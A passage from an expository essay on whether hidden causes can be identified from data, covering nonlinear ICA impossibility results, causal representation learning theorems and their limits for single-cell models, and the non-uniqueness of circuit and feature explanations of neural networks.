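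The trick depends on the Gaussian's rotational symmetry. Two independent latents spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near the diamond's right-hand corner, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. If the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one latent is Gaussian, *independent component analysis* (ICA) can use this dependence to recover the latents up to their order, sign and scale.

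Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that ICA is very similar to dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, which is some reason to hope that a sparse autoencoder can find particular directions instead of an arbitrary rotation of them. But those directions would be in a network's activations, so finding them would mainly support claims about the model.

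### Nonlinear mixing

Hidden causes in a cell do not combine by adding up in fixed proportions, and neural networks are appealing because they can represent almost any relationship. But with this flexibility, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to identify the latents. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that if nothing limits the mixing function, infinitely many sets of independent latents always fit the data.

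Their construction extends one that Georges Darmois gave in 1952. For two measurements, A and B, the construction first replaces each cell's A with its rank among all cells, as a fraction from 0 to 1. It then ranks the cell's B only against cells that have the same A. This second rank is evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever A is, so it is independent of the first. The steps are reversible, because the first rank gives back A, and A together with the second rank gives back B. The two ranks are therefore independent latent variables that generate the data exactly.

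In the two-gene example, a cell with A = 2 and B = 1.6 gets ranks of 0.98 and 0.50, since 1.6 is the average B for cells with that A. The procedure could also start with B, which gives the same cell ranks of 0.95 and 0.88. One of the "hidden causes" is just gene A on a new scale in the first solution, and gene B in the second. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call this absurd, because on the basis of independence alone any measured variable could count as a hidden cause. One can also transform the measurements before ranking them, and each transformation can lead to another solution. Assuming a particular distribution for the latents does not narrow the choice, since one can rescale a rank to fit any continuous distribution.

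A natural reply is that nobody would train a network to produce anything so contrived, and that a sensible method might still find the real causes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, met this reply by starting from success. Suppose a method has found *disentangled* latents, each of which tracks exactly one true cause, and the true causes are independent. They proved that there is always another set of latents with the same distribution in which every latent depends on every true cause. The construction has four steps:

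1. Replace each latent with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result, using a matrix with no zero entries, so that every new value mixes all the old ones. (Reflections work too.)
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each new latent has its original distribution again.

For example, two latents that are already uniform might have values 0.9 and 0.5. Step 2 turns these into 1.28 and 0. If step 3 takes their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, both results are 0.91, and step 4 converts them into two new latents that both equal 0.82. Lowering only the first original latent to 0.5 lowers both new latents to 0.5. A data generator that first converts the new latents back to the original ones and then proceeds as before will produce exactly the same data, so no method that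 uses only the data can determine which set is the real one.

The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes. Locatello and colleagues note that real processes may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some methods might naturally find the true latents. But under the theorem, a method can do this only if it has an *inductive bias* (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data.

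To see whether existing biases were good enough, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets whose true causes they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Measures that need no knowledge of the true causes, such as how well a model reconstructed its images, did not reliably identify the good models. When settings were chosen using one score on one dataset, then tested using a different score on another dataset, they did at least as well as a random choice 54.9% of the time. These were small image problems and 2018 methods, so the percentages may not carry over to current biological models, but the difficulty of recognising a good model without knowing the true causes seems more general.

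Both theorems concern independent latents, but real causes usually influence one another. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, study the case where the latent causes and the arrows between them are both unknown. They treat solutions as equivalent if they differ only in how the latents are labelled, with the arrows relabelled to match, and in how each latent is scaled. They see "no hope" of narrowing the solutions down this far from a single observational dataset.

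One reason is that a causal link between latent variables can be moved into the mixing function, which turns those variables into observations. Suppose V₁ drives V₂ through V₂ = 0.8V₁ + 0.6U, where U is independent of V₁. A model with latents V₁ and U, and no arrow between them, generates the same data if its mixing function first computes V₂. A researcher could therefore find two independent features in a well-fitted network and wrongly conclude that the corresponding processes in the cell do not interact. Von Kügelgen and colleagues go on to prove that suitable interventions can resolve such cases.

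### Why more data and better models do not help

More observational data help distinguish candidate mechanisms that imply different distributions, such as a chain and a collider. Candidates in the same equivalence class imply the same distribution, so they assign the same probability to any observational dataset, including held-out test data. A better fit can't distinguish them either, because even a perfect fit only matches that distribution, which every member of the class already does.

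A larger model can make it harder to identify the mechanism from observation alone. Proofs of identifiability work by excluding candidate mechanisms, and a more flexible network can represent more candidates. For example, linear mixing of non-Gaussian latents is identifiable, but it is no longer identifiable when the candidates include every smooth, invertible mixing function.

Training may still end at the same member of the class every time, perhaps because the procedure favours simple solutions. Agreement between training runs is evidence about the cell only if we have an independent reason to think the cell's mechanism is simple in the same way.

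A trained network may well have found the true causes, but the proofs show that its fit to observational data cannot by itself justify believing that it has.

### What observation does settle

Enough coin tosses determine the chance of heads, even though they never determine μ or σ. Similarly, under all three two-gene mechanisms, B averages 1.6 among undisturbed cells in which A is 2. In general, enough observation determines the conditional distribution P(Y | X), the probability of each output Y given inputs X, at least for inputs that occur.

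In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) give a theory of how scientists can learn about the world from a whole neural network without interpreting its parts. In a traditional scientific model, each variable and parameter is supposed to represent something. They argue that the parts of a neural network generally do not, and give the example of a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Scientists can still learn from the whole network because it approximates a definite property of the world. The best possible predictor gives the average of Y for each X if training minimises the squared error, and the median if it minimises the absolute error.

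Their worked example uses the grades of Portuguese school students. A network that predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded attributes of a student had a mean squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on Portuguese grades alone. A researcher who wants to know the expected mathematics grade for a given Portuguese grade can't get it directly from the network, which requires the other attributes as inputs too. The researcher instead averages the network's predictions over students with that Portuguese grade. If the network were the best possible predictor, this average would be exactly right.

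Freiesleben and colleagues also estimate the error for a real network. The two grades were clearly related for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20. Outside that range there were few students, and the uncertainty was large. Their full error estimate assumes that training would be right on average over many datasets, which they admit nobody can test. They also insist on averaging over realistic students, whereas many interpretability methods feed a network combinations of inputs that never occur. Using such combinations is reasonable for auditing the model, but the data provide little evidence about what the right output for them would be.

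Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single model elements "a hopeless enterprise", which seems too strong. Much of their evidence concerns individual units in image networks, whereas researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions spread across many units. Their positive argument does not depend on such analysis being hopeless. It would hold even if every part of the network were meaningless, so it is a more secure basis for learning from a model than any reading of its features.

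The method of Freiesleben and colleagues establishes only association. They say it cannot show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics, because that requires data from interventions or strong assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. With the right assumptions, a predictor can sometimes help estimate a causal effect. The researcher sets one input to a chosen value for everyone, leaves the other inputs as measured, and averages the predictions. This gives the correct effect if the model is accurate and the other inputs are the right ones to hold fixed.

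The bystander gene shows why that condition matters. When the regulator is measured exactly, the best model predicts severity from the regulator alone, so changing the bystander's value never changes the average prediction. The conclusion that the bystander has no effect is correct under the fork but wrong under the chain, where raising the bystander by 1 would raise severity by 0.8 through the regulator, which the calculation holds fixed. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so the researcher needs evidence from outside the model and its training data to learn which is right. Even then, the calculation would give only the size of an effect, which many different arrangements of molecules could produce.

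## Proofs of when hidden causes can be recovered

The impossibility proofs assume one set of undisturbed measurements and almost no restrictions on how latent variables produce them. *Causal representation learning* is the study of what else a researcher needs to recover both the latent causes and the causal links between them. Several kinds of extra information are enough, including labels, sparsity and experiments. But each theorem guarantees the right answer only if the data and the fitted model meet its demanding assumptions.

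### Labels, time and sparsity

A researcher with labels showing which tissue each cell came from can rule out the rotation that turned stress and growth into (stress + growth)/√2 and (growth − stress)/√2. Suppose that in a second tissue stress has variance 4, while growth still has variance 1. The rotated pair then has a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in that tissue, so only the original pair is independent in both tissues.

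*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to nonlinear mixing. Its theorem assumes that the latents are independent among cases with the same label, that their distributions belong to a standard family such as the Gaussian, and that the labels change those distributions in enough different ways. If the means and variances of n latents both vary, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 labels, or 21 for ten latents. The independence assumption is the weak point for biology. If stress suppresses growth in every tissue, the two are not independent and the theorem does not apply.

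In a long recording, the time of each measurement can serve as the label if the latents behave differently at different times. Time also helps determine which way the causal arrows point, because an effect cannot precede its cause. But sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so most single-cell datasets measure each cell only once.

Sparsity can help even without labels. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work on systems in which every latent has at least two measured variables that depend on it alone. If all the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, data collected without interventions determine the latents and their causal arrows. To meet the first condition, a biologist would need at least two genes that respond only to each hidden process, including processes nobody has discovered yet.

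*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) combines sparsity with labels and lets the latents influence one another. The causal mechanisms must vary across datasets, but no one needs to have performed a clean experiment. Among the models that fit every dataset, the researcher picks the one with the fewest links between latents. These links are undirected and join each latent to its direct causes and effects, and to any other latent that shares a direct effect with it. For n latents and L links, the theorem requires 2n + L + 1 sufficiently different datasets, which is 30 for ten latents in a chain.

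This procedure recovers the pattern of links, but some latents may stay blended with others. In the chain stress → growth → division, the recovered version of growth depends on growth alone, but the recovered version of stress may be a blend of stress and growth. A latent can stay blended with a neighbour if that neighbour is linked to all of the latent's other neighbours. If all three latents were linked to one another, each recovered latent could be a blend of all three.

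### One experiment for each hidden cause

Experiments give stronger results. An *environment* is a dataset collected under one fixed condition, such as one silenced gene. A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes and gives it a new distribution. An *imperfect* intervention changes how the variable behaves but may leave it partly dependent on those causes.

Squires and colleagues study the case where the latents influence one another linearly and the mixing function is also linear. They prove that undisturbed data plus one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to determine the latents, the arrows between them and the size of each effect. Only the order and scale of the latents remain undetermined. The researcher does not need to know which latent each intervention changed.

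A small example shows how this works. Call the two latents in their numerical illustration stress (S) and growth (G), and suppose that stress suppresses growth:

S = noise of variance 1

G = −S + separate noise of variance 1

The researcher sees only two measurements, X₁ = 2S − 2G and X₂ = 2G − S. One experiment reduces the variance of stress to 1/4. Another removes the effect of stress on growth and sets the variance of growth to 1. The table lists each matrix row by row.

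| | Undisturbed cells | Experiment on stress | Experiment on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of X₁ and X₂ | 20, −16 / −16, 13 | 8, −7 / −7, 6.25 | 8, −6 / −6, 5 |
| Inverse of the covariance | 3.25, 4 / 4, 5 | 6.25, 7 / 7, 8 | 1.25, 1.5 / 1.5, 2 |
| Change in the inverse | | 3, 3 / 3, 3 | −2, −2.5 / −2.5, −3 |

The inverse covariance matrix is a sum of terms, one for each latent. An experiment on a latent changes only that latent's term, so subtracting the undisturbed matrix cancels the others. For the experiment on stress, the difference is 3 times the matrix whose entries are all 1, and that matrix is the outer product of the vector (1, 1) with itself. Using the vector's entries as weights on the measurements gives X₁ + X₂ = (2S − 2G) + (2G − S) = S, so the researcher has recovered stress without knowing the mixing function.

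The change for the experiment on growth is not a multiple of any single vector's product with itself. Squires and colleagues proved that this happens when the target has a cause among the other latents, so the researcher learns that an arrow runs from stress to growth. Growth is independent of stress during this experiment, and the only combination of measurements uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂, up to scale, is X₁/2 + X₂, which equals G. In the undisturbed cells, regressing G on X₁ + X₂ gives a slope of −1, the true effect of stress on growth.

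Both experiments are necessary. Without the one on growth, the researcher could again move the arrow into the mixing function, and the independent latents S and S + G would fit equally well. The experiment on growth must also be perfect. If it had only made growth noisier while stress still suppressed it, the change in the inverse would have pointed to 1.5X₁ + 2X₂, which equals S + G, and the researcher would have wrongly concluded that there were two independent processes. Imperfect interventions that also alter the effects of other latents are more informative, but in the linear case they reveal only which latents are upstream of which.

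In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) keep the linear mixing but let the latents influence one another nonlinearly. They replace the inverse covariance with the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. For Gaussian data with mean zero, the score at x is minus the inverse covariance times x, so the stress example is a special case. An experiment on one latent changes the score only in the coordinates for that latent and its direct causes. An incorrect unmixing generally spreads the change over more coordinates, so the method looks for the unmixing that makes the fewest coordinates change.

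One perfect intervention per latent is again enough to recover everything except the latents' order and scale. Imperfect interventions are also enough to recover all the arrows if the effects are sufficiently nonlinear, but not if they are linear. Even then, some latents may stay mixed together. For example, the recovered growth variable could still partly reflect stress.

### Nonlinear mixing

A researcher can recover a latent through almost any mixing function by using two different perfect interventions on it. Suppose both interventions give stress, S, a variance of 1, but its mean is 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the second. For any set of measurements x, the researcher can divide its probability density in the second dataset by its density in the first. The mixing function and the way the other latents respond to stress are the same in both datasets, so their effects cancel in the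 ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is S − 1/2, so a researcher who could estimate the ratio accurately could calculate the stress in each cell.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this cancellation to prove their main theorem, which allows causal effects of any form and any smooth, invertible mixing function. The researcher needs at least two distinct perfect interventions on every latent and must know which pairs of datasets share a target, but not what the target is. The theorem also assumes that the number of latents is known and that no causal effects cancel each other exactly. For two latents, undisturbed data and one intervention on each latent are enough, provided the mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another.

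The order of the latents and any smooth, invertible rescaling of each one remain undetermined. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that no further interventional data could determine them. The scale of stress is therefore arbitrary, but the strength of its influence on growth, measured in terms of information, is the same in every solution. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also simulated 50 systems with two latents. In most of them, the model with the correct arrow and intervention targets fitted held-out data best. Fit can distinguish candidate mechanisms here because the data include interventions.

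In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) removed the need to know the pairs, as long as undisturbed data are also available. They also dropped the assumption about cancelling effects and gave an algorithm that provably finds the answer. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) needed only one intervention per latent, but they assumed that the latents influence one another linearly with Gaussian noise.

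| Result | Mixing function | Effects between latents | Data needed for n latents | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | None within a label | At least 2n + 1 labels, if means and variances vary | Order and scale |
| Zhang and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any smooth form | At least 2n + L + 1 varied datasets, for L links | Order, rescaling, some blending and some arrow directions |
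| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Undisturbed data and n perfect interventions | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues (2023) | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | Undisturbed data and n perfect interventions | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Linear, Gaussian | Undisturbed data and n perfect interventions | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any smooth form | 2n perfect interventions in known pairs | Order and rescaling |
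| Varıcı and colleagues (2024) | Smooth, invertible | Any smooth form | Undisturbed data and 2n perfect interventions, pairs unknown | Order and rescaling |

### A test on a light tunnel

Papers that propose new methods mostly test them on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several light sensors. The five hidden causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The experimenters set all five, so they know the right answer. They also chose how the causes depended on one another, so the experiment tests assumptions about real mixing but not about real causal links.

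Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families. They gave the method of Buchholz and colleagues 10,000 images from each of six environments, one undisturbed and the other five each with an intervention on a different cause. The latents it recovered had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true causes, where 1 would be perfect, and it produced very different causal graphs from five random starting points. When Gamella and colleagues replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator, the correlation rose to 0.89, so they conclude that the method is highly sensitive to measurement noise.

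A second method compares different views of the same event, such as an image and a sensor reading, to find the causes they share. It recovered the colours but not the polariser angles, even though one of its views was an almost exact reading of each angle. CITRIS, a method for time series, receives information about which cause the experimenters changed at each step. The average R² between each true cause and the latent meant to represent it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, so measurement noise cannot be the main reason CITRIS failed.

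The images contained the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained with the right answers could read all five causes from new images. Gamella and colleagues tried a wide range of settings, reproduced earlier synthetic results and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule out that a poor choice of network architecture or too little data caused the other two failures. The test covers only one method per family, and later methods may do better. But the tunnel has five causes and a simple, well-understood mixing process, so these failures are a bad sign for using the same methods on cells.

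### Applying the theorems to cells

Squires and colleagues tried their linear method on 90,000 lung cancer cells in which experimenters had overexpressed 83 mutant forms of the cancer gene KRAS. Several mutations at two positions known to drive cancer appeared to act on highly connected latents. Five latents were also associated with survival among 589 lung cancer patients, at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. These results are suggestive, but the researchers had no known set of latents to compare them with. The analysis gave each mutation its own latent, although different mutations of one gene may well disturb the same few processes. A related test on simulated data with a known answer used between one million and 100 million samples, far more than the real dataset contained. Squires and colleagues describe the method's output on biological data as exploratory.

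Foundation models fit the theorems' assumptions even less well. Developers commonly train them to predict withheld gene readings in cells pooled from many studies. If the developers discard the record of which cell came from which condition, the pooled cells form a single distribution, and the impossibility results apply again. Keeping that record would not be enough, because the theorems concern models that fit every environment with the same mixing function and change only the mechanism that the experimenter altered. Training a model to predict withheld readings does not impose that structure.

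The other assumptions have problems of their own, even for a model designed to follow the theorems.

**Invertible mixing.** Each state of the latents must produce distinct measurements. Sequencing detects only some of a cell's RNA molecules. If each molecule has a 10% chance of detection, a gene with ten copies will read zero in about 35% of cells, the same as a gene that is switched off. Some theorems allow for simple added noise, but this loss is not noise of that kind. A process that leaves no trace in RNA cannot be recovered. Pooling data adds another problem, because different laboratories and instruments give different readings for the same cell state. A method that assumes a single mixing function could wrongly attribute a change of instrument to a biological process.

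The assumption of **single-target interventions** often fails too, but it can be partly relaxed. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) note that genetic perturbations affect other genes besides their targets. They allow each experiment to act on an unknown set of latents, provided that n latents have n experiments with linearly independent patterns of targets. For three latents, experiments on the first and second, the second and third, and the first and third would qualify. Perfect interventions then recover the latents up to order and scale, if the noise is additive and some technical conditions hold. Imperfect interventions leave each latent blended with those upstream of it. The theorem covers only linear mixing.

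Large gene-silencing screens may provide enough environments, because they can cover thousands of genes, but they would still need to reach every latent. Atlases of undisturbed cells include many donors, tissues and diseases, but each of these differences probably affects many processes at once. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows this, but with 100 latents and 300 links it would require at least 501 datasets that vary in sufficiently different ways. The precise condition is stated in terms of the latents, so nobody can check it directly before finding them.

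**The right number of latents.** In a linear system without noise, the rank of the covariance matrix gives the number of latents. Noise in every measurement normally makes the matrix full rank, so the number becomes a matter of judgement. The width of a foundation model and the number of features in a sparse autoencoder are design choices. A model with too few latents has to merge separate processes, while one with too many can split a single process into several features that each look meaningful.

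The proofs describe models that match the data's distribution exactly, but real training stops at an approximate fit to a finite sample. The light tunnel results show how far a practical method can then end up from the causes a theorem says it should recover.

A researcher therefore can't cite these theorems as a reason to trust a foundation model's features, and needs evidence about the particular features instead.

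### What accurate models have in common

A separate line of work does apply to ordinary predictive networks. Many networks give an outcome y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the list of activations in the final layer and g(y) is a list of weights for that outcome. Suppose a second network, with activations f′ and weights g′, makes exactly the same predictions. Comparing each outcome with a reference outcome y₀ then gives

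f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If the final layer has d activations, d sufficiently varied outcomes give d linear equations. Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), where the matrix A does not depend on the input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) developed this result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, relaxed the requirement for varied outcomes. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all language models that make the same predictions or in none of them.

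This constrains what models can learn. If a linear probe can read stress from one network's final layer, another linear probe can read it from the other's. But A can be any invertible matrix, so the individual features need not match. Suppose one network has the features S (stress) and G, while another has S and N, where N = S + G. Both predict the rate of cell division, which in this example equals G. The first network outputs G, so ablating S doesn't change its prediction. The second computes N − S, so ablating S does change its prediction. Both results are faithful to the models, but we can't tell from either whether stress affects division in the cell.

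The theorem also compares networks only with each other, so two networks that predict disease severity from the bystander gene could agree perfectly and both be useless as accounts of the disease. The theorem guarantees agreement only when the networks' predictions are identical. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that models can make very similar predictions, by a standard statistical measure, and still have dissimilar representations.

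### Identified but wrong about interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that a researcher can meet every assumption of an interventional theorem, recover the right latents and arrows, and still have a model that predicts new experiments incorrectly. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions on its variables, but someone has to decide which actions in the world count as those interventions.

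Their counterexample has two latents, A and B, with an arrow from A to B. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 in undisturbed data, and raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5 on average. The researcher sees a linear mixture of the two in undisturbed data and in two experiments, one a perfect intervention on A and the other on B. By the theorem of Squires and colleagues, these data identify both latents and the arrow. Someone then takes a new action that, like the experiment on A, gives A a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The model predicts that B will average 0.5, but B averages 1 because the new action also raises it directly.

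The new action was not an intervention on A alone, so the example does not refute the theorem, which covers only actions that meet its assumptions. But it is dangerous to conclude this from the failed prediction alone. A researcher who accepts an experiment as a proper intervention only when the result agrees with the model can never discover that the model is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data counts as valid.

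They also show how easily one can arrive at this rule, by proving that it follows from four reasonable requirements:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
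- An action that creates dependencies absent from the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

At least one of these must be given up. For instance, a researcher could count any action that gives A the intended distribution as an intervention on A, whatever else it does. The model could then be refuted, but a drug with side effects could refute it even if it was right about A. Laboratories can do better by agreeing on a procedure in advance and checking separately for side effects, as with the rescue experiments and independent methods used to test factor A.

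Jørgensen and colleagues point out that artificial neural networks are unusual because it is unambiguous what it means to set a neuron's activation to a chosen value. A researcher can therefore test a causal account of the network without first deciding what counts as an intervention. But if a feature supposedly represents a process in the cell, someone still has to specify which drug or silenced gene would count as changing that process.

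Changing a variable sometimes has no single effect, because the variable combines causes with different effects. In a simplified example from the same paper, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. Raising LDL by 1 raises a heart-disease score by 2, while raising HDL by 1 lowers the score by 1. Both actions raise total cholesterol by 1, but a model fitted to undisturbed data predicts that the score will rise by 0.5. Reversing the arrow does not help. A network feature that merges two biological processes could have the same problem. It might predict disease well in every new group of patients, even though the effect of changing it with a drug depended entirely on which process the drug acted on.

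## Tests of whether one model yields one mechanism

Several descriptions of how a trained network computes its output can pass every test of being faithful to the model, just as different causes can fit the same data. This is true even though researchers can copy a network, set any activation to any value and run it again as often as they like, which they can't do with a cell. A researcher who compares only one description with the world won't know whether another would have fitted better.

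### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched by brute force for rival descriptions of a single network. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. This network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

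For each circuit, they removed all the neurons and connections outside it and ran what was left. They called the circuit perfect if it still gave the right answer on all the validation data, and they found 85 perfect circuits.

They then asked what each perfect circuit computes. Working from the inputs towards the output, they tried to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold that divides its activations into "off" and "on". An interpretation was valid if each neuron's gate, applied to the values of the neurons feeding into it, always gave that neuron's value. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

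One example is a circuit from another XOR network of the same size, for which Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. One neuron in its second hidden layer is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. With the threshold at 0.777, the neuron computes "not both". With the threshold at 0.987, it computes XOR, and the output neuron can pass the answer on. Both interpretations fit all the activations, but they differ on where the network computes XOR.

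Some of the other disagreements are trivial. Two neurons in the first hidden layer compute "not both" and "neither". Some interpretations have the next neuron compute "not both" or "neither", while others have it repeat "not both". "Not both" is true whenever "neither" is, so these gates always give the same result. The totals therefore overstate how many explanations really differ.

### Interchange interventions

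Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. Suppose the algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. To test whether a particular neuron holds the value of "A and B", a researcher runs the network on a *source* input, say A = 0 and B = 1, and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the network on a *base* input, say A = 1 and B = 1, but overwrites the neuron's activation with the recorded value.

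Making the same swap in the algorithm changes "A and B" from 1 to 0 and leaves "A or B" at 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. If the neuron plays the proposed role, the network's output should change in the same way. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of all pairs of base and source inputs for which it does:

accuracy = (pairs where network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

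XOR has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the network uses the value.

Even a perfect score does not single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their first XOR network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each algorithm. A mapping assigns neurons to an algorithm's variables, and the minimal mappings leave out redundant versions. On the second network they tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly, in 12 arrangements. One of the four combines "A or B" with "not both". Another works out the answer and then combines it with "A or B" again, which changes nothing. The score compares only outputs, so an algorithm with an unnecessary step can pass if the network has neurons that can be matched to that step.

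In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, an invertible and usually linear function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and make the swaps in those coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. One assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself.

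Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used *indirect object identification*, a task in which a model reads that Ann and Bob went out and that Bob gave a book to someone, and should answer "Ann". With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this absurdity, but then the result depends on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. That assumption may be reasonable for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model. But nobody has established that the assumption holds for models of cells or proteins.

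### Larger networks and harder tasks

These problems don't seem to arise only because the networks are so small, since they got worse when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit totals are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits.

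Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, but not beyond that. They had expected a fall because a network computing more gates has less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for foundation models, which have to predict many things, but those models are also vastly larger.

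Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they split it and searched the second half, which had layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first half can be joined to any of these, so if the first half contains one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two largely different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, a real, though old, language model. They searched for a subnetwork that could identify indirect objects with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both subnetworks were 100% accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. When the researchers deleted either subnetwork and kept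 everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give.

By the usual standards, each subnetwork therefore seems both sufficient and necessary. But deleting the first leaves 93% of the second in place, so the second should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or a subnetwork that works alone fails when other connections are active. If other connections interfere, the search may have assembled GPT-2's parts into a working mechanism that GPT-2 itself doesn't use. The result is strong evidence that a circuit's accuracy in isolation isn't enough to establish it as *the* mechanism, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs many mechanisms side by side.

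Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the rest of the model running. He asked three small language models two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character often made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This was more common when the model was unsure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

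### Unstable features

Researchers who study biological models often look for features rather than circuits, and a sparse autoencoder's features depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as how many features to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the one with 768. Adding these 657 to the smaller autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing real information.

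Larger autoencoders have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once, which favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

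Leask and colleagues tested whether the features of a large autoencoder could be broken down further by training a second autoencoder on them. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and several others, including one for words that begin with a capital E. In a biological model, a feature for "stressed liver cell" might similarly represent one process or two, depending on the size of the autoencoder.

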